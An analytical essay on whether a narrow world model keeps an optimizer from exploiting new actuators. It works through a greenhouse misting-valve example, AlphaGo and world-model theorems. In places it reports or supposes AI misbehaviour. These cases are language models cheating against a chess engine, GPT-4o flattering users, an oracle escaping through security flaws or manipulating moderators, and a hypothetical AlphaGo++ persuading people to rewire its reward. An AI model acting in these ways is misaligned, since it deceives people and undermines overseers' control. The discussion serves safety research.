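# Whether a narrow world model limits what an optimizer can do with new actuators

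## Agents, actions and world models

An actuator is any output channel through which a system's choices change something outside it. Examples include a relay that switches a heater, a robot's gripper, a web connection and permission to send email. Engineers can add actuators to an artificial intelligence (AI) system long after its training ends. The system then has controls that its training did not cover, and what it does with them depends a good deal on what it can predict about the effects of its actions.

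The running example is a greenhouse controller whose only job is to keep the air between 18 and 32 °C. It has two actuators, a heater and a vent, and its only sensor is a thermometer. Later the owner connects it to a misting valve that draws on a tank the neighbours also depend on.

### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by acting and receiving a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, gives the standard framework. An agent (engineers say "controller") and its environment interact in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its current situation, called the state s, and picks an action a. One step later it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state s'. The transition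 function, P(s'|s,a), gives the probability that s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s.

Suppose the greenhouse is at 33 °C and the controller opens the vent. The transition function might give a probability of 0.7 that the thermometer reads 31 °C ten minutes later, 0.2 that it reads 32 °C and 0.1 that it still reads 33 °C. For any one state and action, these probabilities add up to one. The reward could be 1 for every step in range and 0 for every step outside it. The agent aims for a high total reward over time, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one.

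The action set is the list of choices open to the agent at a given moment, and it can vary with the state. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that may search, wait or recharge when its battery is low, but only search or wait when the battery is high. The greenhouse controller has two on-off controls, so it always has four combinations to choose from.

According to the chapter, the line between agent and environment marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". This distinction matters a great deal for new actuators. An agent may know exactly how a puzzle works and still be unable to solve it. It can also have complete control of a switch without any information about what the switch is connected to.

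A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to the action it takes. A simple policy for the greenhouse might turn on the heater below 18 °C, open the vent above 28 °C, and otherwise do nothing. A frozen policy has learned parameters that no longer change after training. It still responds to the thermometer, but always by the same rule.

### Optimizers

An optimizer is a process that selects actions or policies because they score well on some objective. The process that trains the greenhouse controller is an optimizer because it adjusts the controller's parameters to increase reward. The trained controller is also an optimizer if it compares possible actions before each move and picks the best one. If it only applies a stored rule, it is the product of an optimizer but not an optimizer itself.

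Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer more strictly, as a system that searches internally through options and scores them against an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer in this sense, because its designer did the search that produced it. A trained network that runs such a search has its own objective, which may differ from the one used in training.

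In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects that this strict sense leaves out a lot of effective steering. A thermostat runs no search, and a heat-seeking missile may not either, yet both push the world toward a target. Demski grants that the most powerful controllers people know how to build, such as chess programs, contain a search. He notes that the search in such systems ranks options by their predicted results, while the system's success depends on the actual results. A greenhouse controller that plans by predicted temperature will drain a tank just as fast whether or not its model includes the tank.

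### World models, explicit and implicit

A world model is whatever in a system predicts the results of an action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) defines it formally as any approximation of the transition function P(s'|s,a) that never differs from the true value by more than a known bound ε.

Other researchers use "world model" in a weaker sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count a network as having one if its internal activity represents the current state of the world in a simple and non-trivial way. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network tracks the robot's position on a floor plan. They deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work. This definition is too weak for a question about actuators, because a controller could have a perfect map of the greenhouse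 that includes the valve, but no estimate of what happens when the valve opens.

Some systems keep their world model as a separate part and plan with it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls such a model explicit, because it gives the agent direct access to a learned transition mechanism that it can use to simulate future states. For each possible sequence of actions over the next hour, a greenhouse controller of this kind would predict the temperatures and add up the expected reward. It would then carry out only the first action of the best sequence, read the thermometer and plan again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

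In other systems the model is implicit in the policy. The rule "open the vent above 28 °C" contains no forecast, but it works only because open vents cool hot greenhouses, which is also why training produced it. Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable policy can contain a full predictive model without a separate module for it. An implicit model is harder to put to new uses. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that policies learned directly from demonstrations struggle to predict the results of alternative behaviour because they don't explicitly represent how the environment responds.

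A world model does not have to cover everything. Zhu calls an internal representation "control sufficient" if an agent that works from it can do as well as one that works from its entire history of observations and actions. A narrow world model covers only the variables of the agent's own task. For a controller with a heater, a vent and a temperature target, such a model may be close to control sufficient. Water levels and neighbours do not affect the controller's reward, so training does not push it to represent them.

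### The misting valve

Misting cools a greenhouse because water takes up heat as it evaporates. Evaporating one gram of water into a cubic metre of air cools the air by about 2.5 °C, according to a 2012 review, *Covering Materials Incorporating Radiation-Preventing Techniques to Meet Greenhouse Cooling Challenges*. Misting can cool the greenhouse well below the outdoor temperature. A vent cannot do this because it only exchanges indoor air for outdoor air. In a 2015 tomato trial, *Regulation of Vapor Pressure Deficit by Greenhouse Micro-Fog Systems Improved Growth*, the midday average on a sunny August day was 34.7 °C in the untreated part of the greenhouse, which would give the example's controller a reward of 0, and 31.5 °C in the part with fog, which would give it a reward of 1.

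Misting draws water from the shared tank. Greenhouse Management's *temperature check*, a trade-press guide, puts the water use of fog systems at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 gallons a minute for every 1,000 square feet of floor. A 10,000-square-foot house would therefore use 960 to 1,920 gallons in eight hours. If the tank holds 5,000 gallons and nobody refills it, misting alone would empty it on the third hot day at the higher rate, or on the sixth at the lower.

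Opening the valve is useful inside the controller's domain and harmful outside it, and a system can estimate one effect without the other. But an empty tank gives no mist, so a very good model of temperature would eventually have to include the water level. Even then, the model would represent the water only as a supply of cooling, and the reward would still not include the neighbours' loss.

When a third on-off control is installed, an electrician runs a cable, a programmer adds a command, and the controller's four possible combinations become eight. The laws of evaporation already determine what the four new combinations will do, but the controller's estimate of the transition function has no entries for them. Zhu handles such cases with an extra variable for the agent's embodiment, meaning its particular body or interface with its sensors, actuators and tools. Adding an actuator changes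 that variable but does not by itself change the controller's parameters, or therefore any prediction it can make. The same is true of software, where permission to send email is also a connection. If a new tool comes with a written description, that description may change what the system can predict.

The example could arise in practice. GreenLight-Gym, a simulator for developing greenhouse controllers, has six controls, which *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) lists as heating, carbon dioxide, thermal screen, ventilation, lighting and blackout screen. A controller trained there and then installed in a greenhouse with misting would have a valve it had never operated.

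### Exploiting an actuator and triggering it by accident

A controller exploits an actuator when it uses the actuator because its effect serves the objective. It triggers an actuator by accident when that effect plays no part, as when a random output opens the valve or a command code happens to match an old one. On a single afternoon the two can look identical, and the tank loses the same water either way. The difference shows over a summer, because a controller that exploits the valve opens it whenever the house is hot, while accidental openings wouldn't be expected to follow the weather.

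*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes distinguishing agents from other systems by whether they would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock stuck in a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would lie there just the same in a wider pipe. The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the squares are icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. Reversing the odds of where the cheese is swaps these two figures. A mouse that was after the cheese will then head left, provided it has had some chance to learn of the change.

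We can apply the same test to the valve by supposing that the plumber connected it to a hot pipe, so that opening it warms the house, and that the controller can learn this. A controller that still opens the valve on hot afternoons was never using it to cool the house. One that keeps the valve shut by day and opens it on cold nights is exploiting the valve.

The test is awkward to apply to frozen systems. If a heater is rewired so that it cools, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which adapt only if someone retrains them. In the greenhouse, then, the training process exploited the heater and the vent,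 and the frozen rule preserves the result. The valve was added after training, so its cooling effect played no part in selecting the rule. If the system uses the valve because doing so serves the objective, something other than that selection must explain why.

The definition of agency in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires that a system be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This requirement is a stipulation, and it doesn't establish how much a real controller has to represent, or in what form, before it can use a valve well.

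### How a system could come to know what the valve does

"Knowing" here means having a usable prediction, explicit or implicit. A controller could have such a prediction about the valve before anyone installs it. The temperature-only controller does not, but a large language model in the same role might. Zhu observes that the text used to train such models contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict text can teach a model something about how the world responds. Without ever having opened a valve, such a model could plausibly predict that mist cools the air and that tanks run dry. Zhu cautions that this training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long periods.

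Someone could also tell the system what the valve does. If the system reads text, a sentence in its input may be enough, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. A controller whose only input is a thermometer can't receive such a message, so its engineers would have to rewrite its model or retrain it in a simulator that includes the valve. What the system learns also depends on the message, which could describe the valve's use without mentioning the harm, as in "opening this cools the house by three degrees."

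The remaining possibility is that it finds out by trying. Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them, and it requires a system that still learns in some way. Engineers have a classical version called system identification. In the greenhouse it could rest on an equation such as

T(next) = T(now) + b₁ · heater + b₂ · vent + b₃ · mist + noise,

where each control counts as 1 when on and 0 when off, and b₃ is the unknown effect of the valve. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C and the other terms are known, sixteen separate openings fix b₃ with a standard error of a quarter of a degree. The controller would then have what it needs to exploit the valve for temperature. It would have learned nothing about the tank, because the equation has no term for it. The trials would also have used real water, and Zhu lists this among the general difficulties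 of learning in the physical world, where experiments can do damage and often nobody can reset the scene afterwards.

Before the controller had the valve, it had never harmed the neighbours, and there are two possible explanations. One is action confinement, safety that comes from having few or weak actuators. The controller had only a heater and a vent, and neither could affect the tank. The other is knowledge narrowness, safety that comes from a system lacking knowledge of what its actuators could do for its objective. The controller's behaviour with its original two controls could not show how much protection knowledge narrowness would give without action confinement. Adding the valve raises the question of whether the controller's ignorance of everything except temperature keeps it from misusing the new control, or whether the neighbours' water had been safe only because the controller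 had no way to reach it.

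## The argument that an agent cannot misuse what it does not model

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat former world Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plays by placing stones on a board of 361 points. David Spies has asked why it never arranges its stones to spell out a death threat and frighten its opponent into resigning. A threat might work very well, and AlphaGo could make one using only legal moves.

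Spies argues that AlphaGo wouldn't write threats on the board because its model of the game contains no human psychology, and so nothing about how an opponent weighs winning against staying alive. He argues that neither infinite computing power nor training on a much larger board would change this, so the cause isn't a lack of intelligence or a board too coarse for legible writing.

Suppose that one move would complete a threat and another is an ordinary good move. AlphaGo estimates a 30% chance of winning after the threatening move and 55% after the other. If 40% of human opponents would read the threat and resign at once, the real chance of winning with it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the threat is the better move. AlphaGo will still choose the other move, because its estimates assume that the opponent keeps playing. More computing power would make these estimates more precise but would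 not remove that assumption.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) describes behaviour that fits this account. When AlphaGo's search finds that the opponent can force a win, the program picks moves more or less at random. It does not choose the move most likely to trick the opponent, because its search models the opponent as a perfect player. AlphaGo therefore does not exploit human error even within Go, where doing so would require no knowledge of language.

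Spies then imagines using a superintelligent oracle, a system that only answers questions, to pick stocks. The oracle can look things up by sending web requests to Wikipedia. People he spoke to thought this dangerous because the oracle might find an unknown security flaw and escape through it, or send queries that would catch the moderators' attention and manipulate them. Spies guesses that an oracle naively trained with this access would do neither, because its model of web requests would contain no such flaws, even if they exist and the right request would trigger them. He conjectures that even asking it for an exploit would be safe, since it would look for one in its model and not in the world.

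The argument is weaker for the oracle than for AlphaGo. Playing Go against a copy of itself doesn't reward AlphaGo for knowing about people, but stock prices depend on what people fear, how companies are run and sometimes the flaws in their software. An oracle good enough to beat the market would have to model some of this, and it could read about much of the rest on Wikipedia.

A similar argument concerns chess programs. Stephen Omohundro claimed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that even a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources, unless someone designed it very carefully. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers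 defined. No amount of computing power, the post argues, could lead the program to strategies outside that space.

This does not explain why AlphaGo makes no threats, because a threat expressed in stones is a sequence of legal moves and so lies inside the search space. AlphaGo makes none because it does not predict what effect they would have. The post also concedes that a wider search space would be dangerous. It says that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But that drone has some model of its targets as well as a weapon, and connecting a new actuator to a narrow system would not supply such a model.

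### The four premises

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An optimizer selects actions by their predicted outcomes.
2. Its model omits effects outside its task domain.
3. It therefore never chooses a plan for the sake of those effects.
4. The model stays that way.

If all four hold, the system will not exploit the omitted effects, whatever actuators it has. The third follows from the two before it. A planner gives each action a a score

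score(a) = Σ P(x|a) · U(x),

where x runs over the outcomes that its model can describe, P(x|a) is the predicted probability of each outcome, and U(x) is its value to the objective. An effect that the model can't describe appears nowhere in the sum. It could be ruinous or wonderful, and the ranking of actions would be the same. This rules out plans but not accidents.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives a related criterion using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes represent the agent's action and its utility. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable X only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through X to its utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) treats the two halves of this chain separately. The agent cannot influence X without a path from its decision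 to X, and it cannot gain by changing X without a path from X to its utility. In the greenhouse, a complete chain runs from the valve through air temperature to the reward, but the chain from the valve to the neighbours' water does not continue to the reward. The controller therefore has no incentive to deprive the neighbours of water, though it may well do so as a side effect of making mist.

The argument depends on whether the diagram shows the world or the agent's model of it. In a real game, stones can frighten an opponent into resigning, so a diagram of the world allows an incentive to frighten people. AlphaGo's own model lacks the arrow from stones to fear. Learning cannot create a causal link that doesn't exist in the world, but this one does exist, so the protection lasts only as long as the model omits it.

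### Selecting by results

The premise about predicted outcomes holds for planners. Demski writes in *Selection vs Control* that a search inside a model "can only do as well as its model can tell it". But other optimizers try options and keep the ones that work. Natural selection, for example, filters genes by what survives, without any forecast. Such an optimizer can end up using an effect that nothing in it represents, as some evolved and trained systems have done in experiments.

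Russell's commercial example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They are not particularly intelligent, and their designers typically score them by how likely a user is to click. Since predictable users are easier to please, an algorithm can raise its score by changing people's preferences until they become more predictable. It can do this without being given a theory of persuasion. Russell argues that this is what happens, and that it pushes users towards more extreme politics. His claims about how far feeds have changed politics, which include the resurgence of fascism, go well beyond what the mechanism alone can show.

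Selection by results can reinforce an effect only after it has occurred. Every item in a feed may influence someone slightly, but stones would almost never form a readable threat by chance. The objection is therefore serious for systems that trained with the actuator or that keep learning once they have it, but it has little force against a frozen system given a new actuator.

### What self-play leaves out

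AlphaGo's ignorance of people comes from its training, not from the rules of Go. A reader who replied to Spies pointed out that the program learned mainly by playing itself or imitating top players, which gave it very little information for modeling humans. The reader expected that it would learn intimidation reasonably well if its makers trained it the same way against a very accurate simulation of a human, especially one that did not adapt. The reader accepted Spies's explanation, but the reply makes that explanation much less reassuring, since the program would learn to intimidate with exactly the same moves available to it.

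Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained policies specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The policies won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, by causing it to make serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could carry it out unaided. The core weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

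An optimizer can evidently learn to exploit an opponent's flaws through legal moves once its training includes that opponent. But Wang and colleagues exploited flaws in how the opponent played Go. To learn to intimidate, an optimizer would need a simulated player who can read words and cares about staying alive, which is a lot more to simulate.

### Whether a narrow model stays narrow

Some systems, notably language models with broad knowledge from pretraining, never had a narrow world model. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told language models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. When the models couldn't win, they sometimes cheated. In one losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". An ordinary chess program has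 no representation of fairness. But the language models could also do more than submit chess moves, so the experiment does not show whether they cheated because of their broader knowledge or their extra options.

A narrow model might also grow. Russell imagines AlphaGo++, a successor to AlphaGo designed more like a human-level AI. It would not assume that the world is just a Go board, because that would leave too much unexplained, including where its opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it would learn that other beings exist. It would test whether they could interpret patterns of stones, and would eventually persuade them to reprogram its reward signal so that it always counted as winning.

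Russell agrees with Spies that AlphaGo's model contains only the board. AlphaGo++ gets its wider model from a different design, which looks for explanations and runs experiments, and not from computing power alone. Russell adds a reason to expect a capable learner's model to expand beyond its original domain. Anything the model can't explain makes it less accurate, and the explanation may lie outside that domain, as the tank's water level does for the greenhouse controller.

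Engineers could try to stop a system's knowledge from spreading into a particular subject. In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, asked how one would build an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. Most facts are linked to many others, so the system might well construct something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the same job. A good mathematician would have similar trouble avoiding learning whether 333 is prime, because its digits add up to 9, which means it is divisible by 9, and multiplying 3 by 111 also shows that it isn't prime. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make such an exclusion last, though he allowed that a partial one might be good enough in practice.

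A proposal on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, depends on an exclusion of this kind. A "behaviorist genie" would understand objects and technology but model human minds only in a restricted way, which could make it less able to manipulate its programmers. The restriction would also prevent it from helping with problems that require understanding people. Its makers would need a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something that humans partly affect. Keeping the genie ignorant would therefore take constant work, whereas Spies expects ignorance to persist by default. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that the idea was so unlikely to become relevant that it wasn't worth working on before more urgent things.

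### Rich domains

The opposing view is based on how much there is in the world to exploit. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search through all its best strategies and can't use its known mechanics to rule out particular outcomes. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that nearly every practical task is in a rich domain, because most things in the world affect many others. Chess has a fixed list of legal moves, but a player in a real game could also bribe the opponent with candy, switch the pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. A machine might even use badly designed circuits as a radio to reach a nearby network.

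Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A novice can't foresee a top chess program's moves, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In a domain as small as tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategies can draw against a perfect player. Yudkowsky adds that even this holds only if the player can't turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human.

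For new actuators, the most troubling part of this view is that designers may not know the harmful effects, and so can't rely on the system's model omitting them. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people from the eleventh century. They wouldn't recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. Similarly, Spies could check his oracle for every exploit known to security experts and miss one that the oracle had found on its own.

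But a particular system may never find the options that a rich domain contains. A greenhouse belongs to a rich domain too, yet the temperature-only controller still models only temperature. Arbital makes its claim about superintelligences, proposing at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if its options go beyond those of a system that only handles formal proofs. Some causal connections seem useless even to a superintelligence. A pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational influence on the moon, but an AI presumably couldn't isolate any effect that it could control.

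A chess program has no arm to upset the board with, and it doesn't represent the board as a physical object. The novice's confidence is harder to interpret because Yudkowsky's example doesn't make clear which of these facts the novice is relying on.

### Testing for confinement and ignorance

One way to tell whether limited actions or narrow knowledge kept a system harmless is to change one at a time while keeping its objective fixed. An actuator test gives the system more actions without changing its model. If it exploits the new actions, its limited actions were keeping it harmless. A knowledge test widens the model without changing the actions. If the system then exploits outputs it already had, the barrier was its narrow knowledge. A system that stays harmless in both tests may have had both barriers, each sufficient on its own, or its objective may have given it nothing to gain from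 exploiting its outputs.

People who agree that chess programs are harmless can disagree about why. In the discussion of an online essay, *Chess bots do not have goals*, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, attributed their harmlessness to their very small action space. Someone can generate all the possible outputs in advance and check that none is dangerous. The essayist replied that the narrowness of the training environment mattered more than the number of outputs. In the essayist's view, even a language model that had learned to play chess well would not acquire a wider desire to win.

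AlphaGo passes the actuator test. Suppose its engineers add an output that rings a loud bell beside the human player. The bell might ruin the player's concentration, but no prediction in AlphaGo's search connects it with winning, so AlphaGo would ring it only by accident. The knowledge test has a different result. With an accurate model of the human player, AlphaGo's estimate for the threatening move rises from 30% to 58%, making the threat its best move. Checking the outputs in advance would not have prevented this, because no single stone is a threat and twenty black stones can form more than 10³² different patterns. Only a lack of knowledge kept AlphaGo from making threats, but drugging its opponent would also require an actuator that does more than place stones, however much AlphaGo knew about drugs.

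An ordinary spam filter predicts from a message's words whether it is spam, then sends it to the inbox or the junk folder. If engineers add a button that sends email, the filter can't predict what sending would achieve, so it passes the actuator test for the same reason as AlphaGo. It also does fairly well on the knowledge test, because even a brilliant filter couldn't write a threat with only two outputs, and a person can easily work out the worst that either output could do to a given message. The small-action-space explanation therefore fits the filter much better than it fits AlphaGo. The explanation is still incomplete, because a filter that sorts a hundred messages a day has some control over what its user reads. If its score depended on the user's later behaviour, as in Russell's feeds, a good model of the user would let it exploit that control.

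A chatbot without tools has a broad model and few actions. The text it learned from already covers people, software and money, so the knowledge test changes little. Its confinement is also incomplete, because its words affect whoever reads them. One commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* contrasted AlphaGo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had learned to get users' approval by flattering them. The commenter cited an estimate that AlphaGo has only about 8.2 million parameters, and doubted that a complex picture of the world would fit in them. The chatbot is most likely to fail the actuator test. If someone connects it to an email account, it can already predict what a message to the owner's bank might accomplish. Whether it sends one depends on its objective and any remaining restrictions.

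## How much an agent must know about an action to use it reliably

AlphaGo ignores threats because its search ranks moves by predicted results. Many controllers apply a stored rule without ranking anything. Richens and colleagues proved that if such a controller succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks using a new valve, its rule must contain information about what the valve does. Their theorem depends only on how well an agent performs, not on its design or training.

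### Depth, failure rate and the bound

The theorem is about agents that can be given different goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Each sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, on the next step or eventually. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, "Cool the house to 25 °C, then close the vent, then let the house warm to 28 °C" has depth 3.

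The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate at a goal it rarely achieves, if no policy could do much better. The theorem assumes that δ holds for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of them.

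A policy determines a model if someone who sees only the policy can work out the transition probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues give a procedure for doing this, which sets the agent various goals and records the first action it picks for each. If P is the true value of P(s'|s,a) and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with P = 0.5 and an agent that handles goals up to depth 101, the error in the agent's estimate of P is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, if its failure rate is zero, and at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10 if its failure rate is 0.5. So even an agent that does only half as well as possible at deep goals must contain a fairly good estimate of the probability.

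The bound is much looser for rare outcomes. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and no failures, it permits an error of 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. A very capable agent may therefore contain no information about an outcome that follows an action one time in a hundred, such as a valve sticking open.

The theorem shows that the information is in the policy. It does not show that the agent plans with it.

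### Recovering a model from bets

The proof turns each transition probability into a bet. Suppose that opening the vent at 33 °C brings the next reading to 31 °C with probability 0.7. The agent's goal is to open the vent at 33 °C ten times and win a bet on how many times it gets 31 °C. It bets on six or fewer by switching on the heater as its first action, or on more than six by opening the vent. Between attempts it only has to bring the house back to 33 °C, and nothing it does then changes the odds, so its only real decision is which bet to make.

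"At most six" wins with probability 0.35 and "more than six" with probability 0.65, so a perfect agent opens the vent first. If the threshold rises from six to seven, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, and the agent switches. The switch at seven out of ten shows that P is about 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take any bet that is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It could switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate of P would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

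More attempts narrow the range but make the goal deeper. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (acting in the right state and getting a particular result), and the opening bet adds one more, so a goal with fifty attempts has depth 101.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04, so the error was about half as large for an agent that could handle goals four times as deep. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

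The procedure worked even though the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply to the agents, all of which failed completely at some goals. But these agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model that is already there. The claim that agents without an explicit model must contain an implicit one rests on the proof.

### Agents with one step or one goal

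A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal while its policy puts no limits on any transition probability. If every action in an environment has the same effect, for example, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value. In the greenhouse, a controller maximizing the chance of 31 °C at the next reading needs only to rank the vent above the heater, whether the vent works 70% of the time or 20%.

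A ranking of actions is still information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much of this information is in a specialist's policy, meaning one that is optimal for a single reward. If every possible environment is equally likely at the start, learning that policy provides, on average, exactly S × log₂(A) bits about the environment, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The result covers policies that involve no randomness or memory, with rewards that depend only on the state.

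For a greenhouse with 20 possible readings and four combinations of heater and vent, this comes to 40 bits. Adding the misting valve raises the number of combinations to eight and the total to 60 bits. The extra 20 bits provide one bit per reading, just enough to record whether the valve should be open. A full model of the enlarged greenhouse would need 20 × 8 × 19 = 3,040 independent probabilities.

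A system that only has to cool the house needs to know little more about the valve than "open when hot", which is a problem for anyone relying on narrow knowledge to limit what the system can do. It would need a detailed model of the valve only to be good at everything the valve makes possible.

Most practical systems have more than one goal, but far fewer than all possible goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) studies robots that aim for a limited set of results, such as having a certain block in the gripper. It proves that an agent that achieves such results must contain a partial model covering the actions and situations that lead to them. For picking up a block, that includes situations where the hand is beside the block but not those where it is across the room. By the same reasoning, a controller could use its heater and vent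 very well without containing any model of a valve.

### What follows for a new action

None of these papers considers adding an actuator to a trained system, so this is an inference from the theorem. Suppose the owner installs the misting valve and the controller's policy contains no information about the valve's effect. Two greenhouses could differ only in that effect. In one, opening the valve at 33 °C brings the next reading to 31 °C with probability 0.9. In the other, the nozzles are clogged and the probability is 0.1.

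The policy makes the same choices in both houses, because nothing in it depends on which kind of valve the house has. Suppose it is offered a bet on whether more than five of ten openings will produce 31 °C. Whichever side it takes, it has less than a 0.2% chance of winning in one of the houses, while an informed agent would win almost every time. It cannot have a low failure rate in both houses, so a policy that carries no information about what an action does cannot be reliably competent at long goals in the enlarged environment.

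The word "reliably" matters because the controller could get lucky in the house it happens to occupy. The theorem also applies only when the controller must bet before it can try the valve. A system that can try the valve first could learn the missing information, and the theorem doesn't limit how quickly.

The inference also applies only to goals that involve the valve. Nayebi (2026) makes the general point in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. A controller that leaves the valve shut will achieve its old goals just as often as before, but it may do worse relative to the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues prove that adding an action never lowers the best achievable chance of success, since the old policy is still available, and it can raise that chance a great deal. Suppose that without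 mist the best possible policy keeps the house in range on a hot afternoon with probability 0.6. Its chance of managing five afternoons in a row is about 0.08. If mist raises the daily probability to 0.95, the best possible chance of managing all five becomes 0.77. The old policy's failure rate, measured against the best possible policy, then goes from 0 to 0.9, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

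In that case, the agent misses an opportunity because of its ignorance. The theorem limits the competence anyone can count on, but it does not rule out accidental harm.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, the number of states is finite, transition probabilities stay fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. A shared tank conflicts with most of these assumptions. The thermometer doesn't show the water level, and mist becomes less reliable as the tank empties. If nobody refills the tank, the controller can never return to a state where the tank is full.

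*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions: full observation and a policy that makes no random choices. Randomness weakens the result because an agent that places its bets by tossing a coin wins at least half as often as the best policy while containing no information about the action. The result therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and even then the guarantee is looser than for a policy without randomness. For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the permitted error is about 0.11 with no failures and 0.18 with a failure rate of 0.4. The corresponding figures without randomness are 0.07 and 0.09.

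The extension to hidden states holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. Because the goals in the proof have no deadline, an agent that moves at random will eventually repeat the tested action often enough, so only the opening bet requires any information. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking a long time.

How much an agent must know also depends on whether its goals are about the true state or about what it observes. Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. A controller with no water gauge could be reliably good at goals about the tank only if its policy contained information about what the valve does to the water. The result does not hold in general for goals about what the agent observes. For example, if all states look alike, the best policy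 for such goals does not depend on the transition probabilities. The greenhouse controller's objective is about thermometer readings, so it needs much less information about the tank.

Cifuentes also makes the original assumption of competence easier to meet. The goals in the first proof combine an enormous number of alternative sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. For policies without randomness, the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n/n.

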